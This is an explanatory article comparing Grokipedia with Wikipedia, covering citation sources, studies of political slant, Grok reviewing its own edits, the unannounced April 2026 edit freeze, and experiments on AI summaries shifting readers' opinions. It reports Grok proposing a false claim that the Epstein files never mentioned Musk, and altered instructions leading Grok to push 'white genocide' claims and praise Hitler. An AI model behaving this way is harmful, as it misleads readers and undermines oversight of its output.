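Grokipedia articles are more likely than Wikipedia articles to cite at least one unreliable source, partly because Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources in total at launch. The share of all citations that go to unreliable sources is a fairer comparison, and that share was still nearly twice as high on Grokipedia.

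Critics who think Wikipedia's list is slanted will not accept it as a measure of a rival, so Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the test with quality scores that other researchers had built from several expert ratings of news sites. Domains in the upper part of that scale made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The share of very low-quality domains was three times as high in Grokipedia, but still only 0.03% of its citations. Both measures leave most of the citations unrated.

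Some of Grokipedia's citations lead back to Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 1,050 links to conversations with the chatbot that X users had shared. One is cited for a sentence near the start of the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. The user began that conversation by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok ended its answer by calling the results "some solid, some speculative". Readers who see the footnote will assume that the claim has a source independent of Grok.

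*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) compares the kinds of institution the two encyclopedias rely on. Its October 2026 version covers 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-revised articles and the Grokipedia articles on the same subjects, collected that September, with nearly 600,000 citations between them. A language model sorted the citations into eight types. News reports made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. The share of citations to academic sources was about 2.7 times as high in Wikipedia as in Grokipedia. The share to think-tank and advocacy-group publications was 2.7 times as high in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, and the share to user-generated material, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as high.

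The difference was large for articles such as "The Holocaust" and "American Revolutionary War" and almost absent for "Switzerland" and "iPod". In articles on history and society, academic works made up 36% of the citations in the average Wikipedia article and 14% in the average Grokipedia article.

The finding on academic sources seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. But they counted websites, while the later study by Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each citation by the work itself, which better shows whose authority an article relies on. About a tenth of the Wikipedia citations in the later study link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and many of those books are scholarly. The two studies also used different sets of articles, almost a year apart.

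The sorting is less certain for borderline sources. A second model agreed with the first on 82% of a test sample. Where the two models agreed, two human coders also agreed with each other 90% of the time, but where the models disagreed, the humans agreed only 30% of the time. News and opinion are particularly hard to tell apart, although confusing them is unlikely to produce a gap as wide as the one in academic sources. The categories also describe a source's type rather than its quality, and a government report may be a better authority on a budget than a journal article.

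### Scoring an article by the slant of its sources

Whether the cited sources lean left or right is a separate matter, which Mohammadi and Yasseri measured with a source-bias score. An earlier draft, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, sets out the method. The researchers take a published dataset that gives news outlets a rating from −1 (left) to 1 (right). An article's score is the average rating of the outlets it cites, with each outlet counted as often as the article cites it:

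score = sum of (citations to an outlet × its rating) ÷ citations to all rated outlets

Suppose Wikipedia and Grokipedia each have an article about the same strike, and both cite three newspapers rated −0.5 (left-leaning), 0 and 0.5 (right-leaning). Wikipedia cites them six, two and two times, so its average rating per citation is (6 × −0.5 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = −0.2. Grokipedia cites them five, two and three times, so its average is (5 × −0.5 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = −0.1. The *bias shift* is Grokipedia's score minus Wikipedia's, or +0.1. This positive shift means that Grokipedia's sources lean less to the left than Wikipedia's, though they still lean left overall.

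Mohammadi and Yasseri found hardly any shift in the near-copies. The rewritten articles shifted to the right on average, although many moved left, and the news outlets they cited most often were still predominantly left-leaning. The strongest shifts to the right were in religion, history, and literature and art. Politics was among the subjects whose text differed most, but not among those whose sources shifted most. The draft listed languages and business, rather than literature and art, alongside religion and history, so the ranking of topics is less certain than the overall pattern.

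The score excludes any source that the dataset does not rate. If the Grokipedia article about the strike also cited twenty blogs and government reports, its score would still be −0.1. The ratings describe outlets rather than individual reports, and they are based largely on the politics of the people who share each outlet's content on social media, in an American context. An article that cites a conservative newspaper in order to rebut it gets the same score as one that relies on it. The calculation also does not use the article's own words, so the two openings about George Floyd could have had the same footnotes and the same score.

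### The slant of the sentences

Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, compared the framing of the two encyclopedias' articles on abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. They used a *classifier*, a program that sorts texts into categories, to score each sentence between 0 (left) and 1 (right). Other researchers had trained it on about 360,000 newspaper articles to tell left-leaning writing from right-leaning.

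Most articles in both encyclopedias scored left of the midpoint, but Grokipedia scored further right than Wikipedia on all six subjects, reaching about 0.6 on cannabis and gun control. Its sentences were also more spread out towards the two ends of the scale, and it often placed right-leaning material nearer the top of the page. Placement matters because people read only a small part of most web pages.

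Six pairs of articles are a very small sample, and the example sentences raise doubts about the classifier. One Wikipedia sentence it labelled left-leaning reports a 2017 finding that waiting periods for gun purchases reduce gun homicides by roughly 17%. One Grokipedia sentence it labelled right-leaning reports that the Czech Republic had amended its charter of rights to protect armed self-defence. Both sentences state facts, though each would please one side in an argument about guns. Choosing many facts that favour the same side could slant an article, but a high or low score doesn't show that any individual sentence is unfair.

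*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compares articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, using Grokipedia's launch version. The researchers mapped who does what to whom in each text and found largely the same relationships in both encyclopedias, but Grokipedia's evaluative language was more moralising and more focused on conflict. US politics seems to have been an exception, since Vlahos and colleagues summarise the study as finding that Grokipedia's introductions on that subject were more flattering than Wikipedia's and put less stress on controversy.

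### Asking language models to judge bias

Vlahos and colleagues tried to measure neutrality directly. They selected 1,394 politicians from a database of government members around the world, all with articles in both encyclopedias. They gave the full text of each article to four language models: Grok, Anthropic's Claude, the Chinese model DeepSeek and the French model Mistral. The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does. Each model rated the article on a five-point scale, from "strongly biased against" the politician (−2) to "strongly biased in favor" (2), and explained its rating.

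On average, the models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 30% of the Wikipedia articles as biased, usually in the politician's favour. All four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, although the difference was smallest for Grok.

The researchers then used experts' ratings of political parties to test whether a party's positions predicted how favourable its politicians' articles were. With other party positions held constant, politicians whose party was one standard deviation further to the economic right (a moderately large step) had Grokipedia articles rated 0.22 points more favourable on a scale from −2 to 2. Wikipedia showed no clear effect of this kind. Politicians from parties more supportive of gay and transgender equality had slightly less favourable articles in Grokipedia and slightly more favourable ones in Wikipedia. These differences are small, but party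 positions together accounted for 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and only 6% in Wikipedia's.

The models that judged the articles disagreed a good deal. Claude rated 25% of all the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. The models gave an article exactly the same rating only 24% of the time, though they seldom judged it biased in opposite directions. A figure such as "39% of the articles are biased" therefore depends mostly on which models the researchers chose. The comparison between the encyclopedias is more reliable, because a model that rates one strictly also rates the other strictly.

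The models that rated the articles can all agree and still be wrong, because most large language models have learned from much the same public text. That text includes Wikipedia, so Wikipedia's tone may have shaped what they rate as neutral. Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition of neutrality from the prompt for 100 pairs of articles and found that 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This shows that the wording of the prompt made little difference, but changing the prompt can't remove a preference that the models acquired in training. A model's rating may also reflect what it learned about a politician in training, as well as the article itself. As with Rozado's sentiment scores for Wikipedia, a favourable article may still be fair.

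Vlahos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet done the obvious check, which is to have people of different political views rate a sample of the same articles. Still, Grok's rating of Grokipedia is hard to explain as favouritism towards Wikipedia's authors, and it counts against the suspicion that rival companies' models simply marked Musk's product down.

### American politicians, left and right

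*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on one country. It compares Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,162 Democrats and Republicans in February 2026, and of 1,614 in November, five days after the midterm elections. A classifier estimated how likely each sentence's author was to support conservatives, and how likely to support liberals. A biography's *lean* is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability.

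One of their examples is a pair of sentences about Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who signed a law in 2019 that banned most abortions once a heartbeat is detectable. Wikipedia reports that he signed it, while Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability of a conservative author at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's.

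In February, 89% of the Republican biographies leaned further right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. Democratic biographies showed almost no average shift, with about half shifting in each direction. Across all 98,013 biographies the researchers could match, which covered people in all fields, the average shift was only 0.002. The November figures for the same politicians were almost identical, despite what appears to have been a partial rewrite of Grokipedia in March.

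Koch and Posztos attribute the difference between the parties to politicians' ideology. They had scores for 1,022 politicians based on votes in Congress, which place members who vote alike close together on a scale from liberal to conservative. In both encyclopedias, the further right a politician had voted, the more conservative the author of the biography seemed, but the slope was about twice as steep in Grokipedia. They conclude that Grokipedia widens the ideological gap between biographies rather than favouring a party, perhaps because the model describes each politician as their supporters would.

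Their own equation suggests a less even shift, equal to 0.067 plus 0.227 times the politician's voting score. A conservative at 0.5 moves about 0.18 to the right, while a liberal at −0.5 moves about 0.05 to the left, roughly a quarter as far. The line crosses zero at around −0.3, so moderate Democrats also move slightly to the right. Zero on the voting scale is not a natural political centre, so one shouldn't read too much into the exact ratio. But the equation describes both a widening gap between liberals and conservatives and an overall shift to the right.

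The researchers also checked whether Musk's allies got special treatment. They compared 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races where it had not. The shift was 0.172 for the first group and 0.156 for the second, a difference well within the margin of error. With so few politicians, the test can rule out a large favour but not a small one.

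The main weakness is that the classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. DeWine has in fact long opposed abortion, and a biography that says more about a conservative's beliefs will contain more conservative-sounding sentences even if it is written neutrally. Length alone doesn't explain the result, which was much the same among the pairs closest in length. Koch and Posztos think only people reading individual sentences could determine how much of the rest is slant.

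### Whether the findings conflict

The three main results sound incompatible when stated briefly: Grokipedia favours the economic right, it moves liberals left and conservatives right, and, like Wikipedia, it cites mostly left-leaning news. The last is the easiest to reconcile with the others, because a writer can portray a conservative favourably using only reports from the New York Times. It also describes where the sources sit on the political spectrum, whereas the other two mostly compare the encyclopedias. Grokipedia can be to the right of Wikipedia and still be left of the midpoint on a scale of American media, as in the example of the strike.

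The other two are harder to reconcile. Vlahos and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives don't get equally kind articles, as they should if Grok wrote about every politician as a supporter would. A likely explanation is in Koch and Posztos's separate figures for conservative-sounding and liberal-sounding sentences. Grokipedia added conservative-sounding sentences and almost no liberal-sounding ones to Republican biographies, but added nearly equal amounts of both to Democratic biographies, so they cancelled out. An average shift of zero for Democrats is therefore compatible with articles that contain more praise from their own side and more criticism from the other, while Republicans mostly get the praise.

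Some of the articles that Triedman and Mantzarlis read fit this explanation. The introduction to Grokipedia's article on Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, mentions "backlash" over her description of Israel as a racist state. Its article on Keir Starmer, the Labour politician, mentions low prosecution rates for child sexual exploitation during his time as chief prosecutor, an accusation that Musk has also made. But the researchers picked these two articles because they differed so much from Wikipedia's, and a conservative-sounding sentence about a Democrat need not be a criticism. The samples differ as well. Vlahos and colleagues studied ministers from many countries and gave each the position of their party, while Koch and Posztos scored individual Americans by their votes.

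The studies agree that where Grok rewrote an article on a contested subject, the result is on average to the right of Wikipedia's. They provide much less evidence on whether that makes it more neutral. If Wikipedia leans left, as some measurements suggest, a modest move to the right could be a correction, but the pattern doesn't look much like one. A correction would presumably reduce one-sidedness, and the Republican biographies became more one-sided. The ratings by the four models also suggest that the shift isn't a correction, though there are doubts about those ratings. Nobody outside xAI can say whether the company asked for this slant, because it hasn't published the instructions that Grok followed.

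### Useful details and 32 errors

None of these comparisons tested whether the articles were accurate. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, checked two Grokipedia articles about himself. The first, titled "Bill Adair", merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002, and listed both 19 years in the minor leagues and a Pulitzer Prize. The second, "Bill Adair (journalist)", was about him alone but contained 32 errors, even though it was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Adair attributes only seven of those errors to Grok inventing details, such as an award from Manhattan College.

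Wikipedia's article on him has about 700 words and, he says, no errors. Grokipedia's has 5,600 words and 32 errors, and it explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. The extra length doesn't account for the errors, because at Grokipedia's rate of one every 175 words, Wikipedia's article would have four. Few reviewers are better placed than he is to catch mistakes in his own biography, but one article can't establish an error rate for the whole site.

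Adair still thinks that Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia. Wikipedia's article about him dwells on trivial events in his career, passes over larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. Grok is good at finding details in obscure corners of the web, he writes, and can add context and balance to articles that need them. A volunteer with an hour for a minor biography will seldom search that widely. Triedman and Mantzarlis also found that Grok had improved the article on the Canadian actress Ellen David. Wikipedia's section on her career was one long sentence listing her films, while Grokipedia had a readable summary and a table of her roles.

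Competition from Grokipedia may have helped Wikipedia too. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, which found that biographies with a Grokipedia counterpart later got more readers and more human edits. Editing increased more where the two versions differed more.

Larry Sanger, a critic of Wikipedia, was lukewarm about Grokipedia's launch version. In *Grokipedia*, Sanger (2025) called the writing "OK" but often "insipid pablum". Several of the errors he found came from bad sources, because Grok didn't weigh conflicting sources as a person would. He suggested that the system should list the points on which it has low confidence and ask subject experts about them.

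## Who edits Grokipedia and who can correct it

Only Grok can change the text of a Grokipedia article. Readers can suggest changes, which Grok approves or rejects. Bill Adair, for example, could have asked for corrections to the 32 errors in his Grokipedia biography, but he couldn't have made them himself. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, controls Grok's instructions and can switch the whole process off. The process stopped in April 2026, and the company made no announcement.

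### From a highlighted sentence to a log entry

In the podcast *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), DiResta calls two-thirds of her own Grokipedia entry "fantastic" and one-third "insane". She says the good part went much deeper than she would expect from Wikipedia. The rest included an untrue claim about 22 million tweets, which she asked Grok to change.

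To make such a request, a reader highlights the passage, chooses the option to suggest an edit and fills in a form. The suggestion enters a public queue with the label "in review". Grok then approves or rejects it, and the label on an approved suggestion changes to "implemented". Each article has a public log of suggested edits and their outcomes.

In Grokipedia's early months, the median suggestion got a decision in roughly three minutes, according to data from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, while a request for comment on Wikipedia usually runs for about a month. That speed helps someone whose biography gives the wrong birth date.

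It is unclear when readers could first suggest edits. The Verge's *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* reports that xAI locked the articles at launch and didn't let people suggest edits until version 0.2, some weeks later. However, the Tow Center's records include ten approved launch-week edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales.

### Grok reviews its own proposals

Grok also suggests edits, which it then reviews. The Tow Center found that these suggestions rose sharply in December 2025 and soon made up more than three-quarters of all suggested edits (CJR, *Grok Is Now Editing Itself*, 2026). Many seem to come from trending topics and daily news on X.

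On January 31, 2026, the day after the US government released a batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed adding to Musk's article that the Epstein files had never mentioned him. The files had mentioned him, and the new batch did so several times. CJR doesn't report whether Grok accepted the suggestion, so the false claim may not have appeared in the encyclopedia.

Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so it doesn't seem to favour its own. In one case, it suggested adding to the article on Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, that she had refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters. It then rejected the addition because it would "dilute focus on notable events with transient social media engagement", a reason a Wikipedia editor might well have given too.

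A second review by the same model can catch a trivial addition like this one, but it is less likely to catch a factual mistake, because whatever led Grok to make the mistake when it suggested the edit may also lead it to miss the mistake when it reviews the edit. Two Wikipedia editors can also share a false belief, but they usually haven't read all the same things.

People still made many suggestions. In a later and larger sample, more than half of the human contributors had suggested only one edit, while 13 users had made nearly 40,000 suggestions, or 42.6% of the human total. The most active user had submitted over 8,000 corrections across 4,000 articles. Wikipedia also depends heavily on a committed minority, but its volunteers can write the site's rules, whereas Grokipedia's contributors can only suggest edits and try to justify them to Grok, which decides whether to accept them.

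### The operator's instructions

Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". CJR adds that it is unclear how much Musk can influence Grokipedia's decisions. The best evidence of what xAI can do comes from its Grok chatbot on X. In 2025, changes to the chatbot's instructions altered its political answers overnight.

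On May 14 of that year, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's earnings. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The statement didn't name the person. xAI promised to publish Grok's standing instructions on GitHub, a public website for software code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also promised a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

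Because of that promise, outsiders could see the next change to Grok's published instructions. Lines added in early July told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if these were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims and began deleting the posts.

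In its full explanation on July 12, xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and instead blamed a software update that had brought back a set of old instructions for about 16 hours. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it tended to answer hateful posts in kind. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault. If this account is right, the line that outsiders had spotted was not the main cause, and the published instructions were not enough to predict how the bot would behave.

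Neither statement presented the political effect as intended. A third case that summer is harder to describe as an accident. On July 10, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was polarisation fuelled by misinformation. Musk called this an idiotic response and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates. The New York Times described the exchange in an analysis of how Grok's answers had changed, and CJR cites that analysis as evidence that Musk manipulated the answers case by case.

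Many people rely on Grok's answers. According to DiResta, users who distrust established fact-checkers routinely reply to posts to ask Grok whether they are true. While studying US government propaganda aimed at Latin America, some of it unattributed, she found people asking Grok in Spanish to check the posts. She thinks Grok often checks posts reasonably well, which makes a sudden change in its instructions matter more.

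None of these incidents involved Grokipedia. A new instruction can change a chatbot's next answer, while an encyclopedia article keeps its old wording until a person or program rewrites it. But xAI can have Grok rewrite articles in bulk, and seems to have done so in March 2026.

### The freeze of April 2026

DiResta first noticed that some suggestions had been in review for more than six weeks, particularly on controversial pages. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, she suggested a routine, well-documented update to the article on SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had just gone public. She received no decision. Other users had suggested the same update, some as early as the day after the June 12 share sale, and were also still waiting.

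She then brought in Ronald Robertson, a research scientist at Stanford. Their report, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026), appeared on August 5. They wanted to look at popular articles, where any remaining activity should be easiest to see. Grokipedia publishes no popularity ranking, but its search box suggests the most-viewed titles that contain a typed word. For example, typing "The" brings up "The Beatles" and "Alexander the Great". Robertson entered each of the 10,000 most common words in the titles of 5.9 million articles and collected over 300,000 pages.

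Of these articles, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, and together they had 225,496. DiResta and Robertson found no decisions from the previous three months. On the ChatGPT article, for example, Grok approved 12 suggestions on April 24, the day they came in, and every later one was still in review. The pattern was the same for leading politicians of both parties and for a second-division football club, so a policy of avoiding politics can't explain it.

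There were 13,002 suggestions waiting for a decision. People kept submitting about 216 a week after April, or only about 3,000 by early August, so most of the backlog seems to date from before the freeze. This suggests that the system left some requests undecided even when it was quick.

Grok's own suggestions had stopped earlier, in stages between March and mid-April, and from late April every new suggestion came from a person. The accounts "grok" and "Grok Editor" made 57.8% of all suggestions in the sample, a lower share than the Tow Center found in the winter, when Grok was most active.

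DiResta and Robertson considered whether a flood of spam had overwhelmed the system. They think it had not, because 97% of the suggestions were tagged as updates of information, and Grok had approved 76.5% of those before the freeze. The tag is weak evidence, since false claims can carry it too, and the Tow Center's records do contain spam, vandalism and attempts to give articles a political slant. The timing is more persuasive, because spam would more likely have caused a growing delay or a run of rejections than a complete stop on one date.

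Grok might also have kept editing articles after the public queue froze. To check, the researchers found about 480 pages that the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had saved both before and after April 24. The body text had not changed in any of them. If Grok had altered even 1% of articles, a random sample of that size would include at least one altered page more than 99% of the time. The sample was not random, but DiResta says she chose popular pages, where changes should have been more likely.

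### Approved edits that became rejections

DiResta and Robertson compared the Tow Center's records with the live site and found that many suggestions once marked accepted were now marked rejected. They trace this to a mass rewrite of the encyclopedia on March 14. Grokipedia ties each suggestion to the passage the user highlighted. When the rewrite altered those passages, the software could no longer find them and relabelled the suggestions as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found".

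Nine of the ten approved edits to Prunella Scales's article now had this label, although the article seemed to include the requested changes. A contributor who looked up an old suggestion could find it marked as rejected even though Grok had changed the text at their request. An acceptance rate calculated from the live log would also be too low.

This is a serious fault in a log. It was probably not deliberate, because a company that wanted to hide its decisions would be unlikely to have left the corrected text in place. The researchers could detect the fault only because the Tow Center had saved a copy of the earlier records from a live feed of edits across the site. That feed was working on January 12 but returned an error page by March 5, well before the editing stopped.

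xAI gave no public explanation. A frequent contributor wrote on X that a member of xAI's staff had acknowledged the delay but couldn't give him an update. DiResta didn't ask the company for comment, because it had answered her last three emails with poop emojis, and she saw no reply from anyone there after the report came out. Grok itself did respond. It confirmed on X that Grokipedia had accepted no edits since April and said something about reworking the model. DiResta wondered whether it was simply repeating her own article, and her interviewer, Kate Klonick, thought that this or the press coverage of it was the likely source. A chatbot's statement about its maker is poor confirmation in any case, and the cause of the freeze remains unknown.

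### What the restart repaired

Grokipedia began accepting edits again in late September 2026, after a pause of more than five months. According to *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, version 0.3 followed around October 1 with a new logo, lists of featured and popular articles, and a redesigned page of live edits that shows more of the recent changes at once. So outsiders can again follow edits across the site. The body of the articles looked much the same.

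Much of the text was still out of date. For Silverman's *Briefing* (2026), a weekly newsletter, Alexios Mantzarlis checked the Grokipedia articles on ten countries that had changed leaders since April, and eight named the wrong head of government. The article on the United Kingdom still had Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Wikipedia's editors had updated their article the same day. The Grokipedia articles on Colombia, Costa Rica, Iraq and Morocco didn't mention the new leaders.

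Some biographies were up to date. In *Slopopedia lurches back*, the blogger Camestros Felapton (2026) noted that Burnham's article now described him as prime minister, and that several people who had died since April were now listed as dead. Grokipedia's articles therefore disagreed about who was prime minister. Some articles also contradicted themselves. The SpaceX article reported the June share sale in its third paragraph but later described it as a future event. The Indian Premier League article named the winner of the 2026 cricket season but also said the season was due to begin in March.

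Mistakes like these are to be expected when a system corrects one passage at a time without checking what else depends on it. Wikipedia's articles can become inconsistent in the same way, but an editor who spots the contradiction can fix both passages at once.

In November, Adair still found Grokipedia's articles "often out of date". The site again showed readers' requests and whether Grok had approved them, but Adair judged it less transparent than Wikipedia. It is unclear whether Grok has worked through the 13,002 pending suggestions, or whether the company has restored the labels that the March rewrite altered.

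### How the text reaches other chatbots

Estimates of Grokipedia's readership vary widely. Similarweb, a web traffic firm, estimated that the site had 6.7 million visits in June 2026 and ranked it about 11,000th in the world. Yet Grokipedia's counters recorded over 83 million views of the article on Barack Obama alone between the launch and August. At June's rate, the entire site would have had only about 60 million visits in that time. Automated programs probably account for many of those views, which would make the counters a poor measure of how many people read an article.

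Other people see Grokipedia's text through AI systems that search the web. DiResta and Robertson report that in March 2026 Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers. Most were in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, with fewer in Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many, but Grokipedia's number is large for a site that was then five months old. The count doesn't measure how many people read those answers or how many of the cited statements were wrong.

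In January 2026, the Guardian put more than a dozen questions to GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model. The answers cited Grokipedia nine times, mostly on obscure subjects such as the pay of Iran's Basij militia and the ownership of an Iranian foundation. The model also cited Grokipedia for incorrect details about the historian Richard Evans, who had been an expert witness against the Holocaust denier David Irving. It didn't cite Grokipedia when asked about the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol or media bias against Trump.

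A dozen questions are too few to establish how often this happens, but the pattern is plausible. Thousands of pages discuss the Capitol attack, and a search system can choose among them. Few discuss the pay of a militia, so one long, confidently written article has a better chance of appearing in the results. Readers are also least likely to notice a mistake on these less-covered subjects.

OpenAI told the Guardian that its web search aims to draw on a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints, and that ChatGPT shows its citations. xAI replied, "Legacy media lies." A citation shows readers that a claim came from Grokipedia, but they must follow Grokipedia's own footnotes to find out whether the claim is based on a newspaper, Infowars or an earlier conversation with Grok.

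The freeze also meant that chatbots could go on citing articles that Grok had stopped maintaining. DiResta objects less to the pause itself than to the company's silence about it. If the company had announced the pause in April, readers and the companies whose systems cite Grokipedia would have known to look elsewhere for later events.

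## Experiments on whether AI-written reference text changes opinions

Comparing Grokipedia's articles with Wikipedia's can show whether they differ in slant, but to learn whether the difference affects readers, researchers have to give people different versions of the same history and then ask for their opinions. Shu and colleagues did this in an experiment published in PNAS Nexus in March 2026. People who read summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave slightly more liberal opinions than people who read Wikipedia, even though the summaries were accurate and nobody had asked the model for a slant.

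### Two protests, four versions

The researchers picked two events from American history. The first was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The second was a campaign for university courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour, which the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups, began in 1968. The coalition's protests led to the first departments of Ethnic Studies.

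The 1,912 participants resembled the US population in age, education, income, political ideology and several other respects. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read one of four versions of the texts about both events. The first group read Wikipedia's articles, lightly edited to match the length of the other texts. The second read GPT-4o's default summaries, which the model wrote in the role of a historian and teacher. For the other two groups, the researchers gave the model questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with the answers a liberal or a conservative might give, and then asked it for a summary. They used the default summaries to test latent bias and the liberal and conservative ones to test prompted bias.

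After each summary, participants answered questions about related current issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged each person's scores across the two events.

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d | Chance that its reader is the more liberal of a random pair |
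|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – | – |
| Default AI | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Liberal AI | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 | 58% |
| Conservative AI | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 | 46% |

*Cohen's d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far individual answers typically fall from the average. Here the standard deviation was roughly 0.7, so a difference of 0.10 gives a d of 0.14. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare experiments that used different scales.

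The last column, which is not in the paper, converts d into the chance that a random reader of the default AI text is more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia. If opinions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this chance is Φ(d ÷ √2), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal curve. A d of 0.14 gives Φ(0.099), or about 54%, compared with 50% if the texts had made no difference.

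The default effect is smaller than Shu and colleagues' wording suggests. They describe a shift from a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one, but both averages lie about halfway between "moderate" (3) and "somewhat liberal" (4), one just below 3.5 and the other just above. The difference is about a tenth of a point, the same as if one reader in ten gave answers a full point more liberal and the other nine didn't change.

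### An effect on everyone but on no group

The default AI text influenced readers as a whole, but when the researchers divided them by ideology, it had no statistically significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives.

This is mostly because the groups were small. About 478 people read each version, and opinions varied so widely that the margin of error for comparing two versions is about 0.09, just under the overall difference of 0.10. If each ideological group made up a third of the readers, a comparison within one group would involve about 160 people per version and have a margin of error of about 0.16. Even if opinions really shifted by 0.10 in every group, the experiment would usually fail to detect the shift in any given group. The liberal text had about twice the effect, and the shift was significant in all three groups: 0.205 points among liberals, 0.177 among moderates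 and 0.190 among conservatives.

Shu and colleagues also ran Bayesian tests, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit a range of possible effects. These moderately supported the view that the default text had no effect within each of the three groups. But the overall effect is roughly the average of the three groups' effects, so it cannot be 0.10 if all three are zero. The tests may have favoured zero because the real effect is much smaller than the effects they compared it with, or the overall result may have been partly luck. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a chance finding, but a result this close to its margin of error needs repeating.

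The conservative text moved conservatives 0.173 points to the right but had no significant effect on moderates or liberals. This may be because readers resist text that goes against their politics, though conservatives didn't resist the liberal text. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's political leaning and made the text less persuasive.

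### Compared with what?

Everyone in the experiment read something, so no group shows what people thought before they learned about the strike or the student protests. The result could mean that GPT-4o moved readers to the left, that Wikipedia moved them to the right, or that both moved them in the same direction by different amounts. In *Generating the Past*, a companion paper that appears to draw on the same experiment, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) write that they do not believe any source, including Wikipedia, can be "unbiased", and that they chose Wikipedia because people consult it. If Wikipedia leans left, as some measurements suggest, GPT-4o's summaries would lean further left, but if it treats these two protests with little sympathy, the summaries might be closer to the middle.

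Each version also had only two texts, one for each event. The researchers set GPT-4o to give its most repeatable answers, so the experiment shows little about how much its summaries vary from one request to the next. With 1,912 readers, the averages are fairly precise, but another pair of summaries might not have had the same effect.

Comparing the liberal and conservative AI texts avoids some of these problems. The same model wrote both, and both contained the facts that the researchers later asked about. Their readers' average opinions differed by about 0.3 points. This difference is the experiment's best evidence that framing alone can change what readers think, and measuring it doesn't require deciding which text is neutral.

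### Clearer writing and better recall

GPT-4o's summaries were also easier to read than Wikipedia's articles, with shorter sentences. Karell and colleagues tested whether this helped people learn. In the first experiment, 193 people read either a ChatGPT summary about the Seattle strike or a blog post about it by experts at the University of Washington. A second, much larger experiment compared AI text with Wikipedia. Readers of the AI text remembered more facts in both experiments (d = 0.48). At that effect size, a random reader of the AI text would remember more than a random reader of the human text about 63% of the time.

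The quiz may have favored the AI texts. In the first experiment, the researchers gave ChatGPT the quiz questions and answers and told it to include that information. In the second, ChatGPT wrote the questions after the summaries were written, using only facts in every version, and the researchers chose three per event. Participants also took the quiz immediately after reading, so it didn't measure what they would remember a week later.

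Given the gain in recall, readers of the default summary may have become more sympathetic to the strikers because they understood the strike better, regardless of the text's slant. Better understanding can't fully explain the shifts in opinion, because readers of the conservative AI text scored slightly higher on the quiz than the other AI readers and moved to the right. But it could explain part of the small gap between readers of the default summary and readers of Wikipedia.

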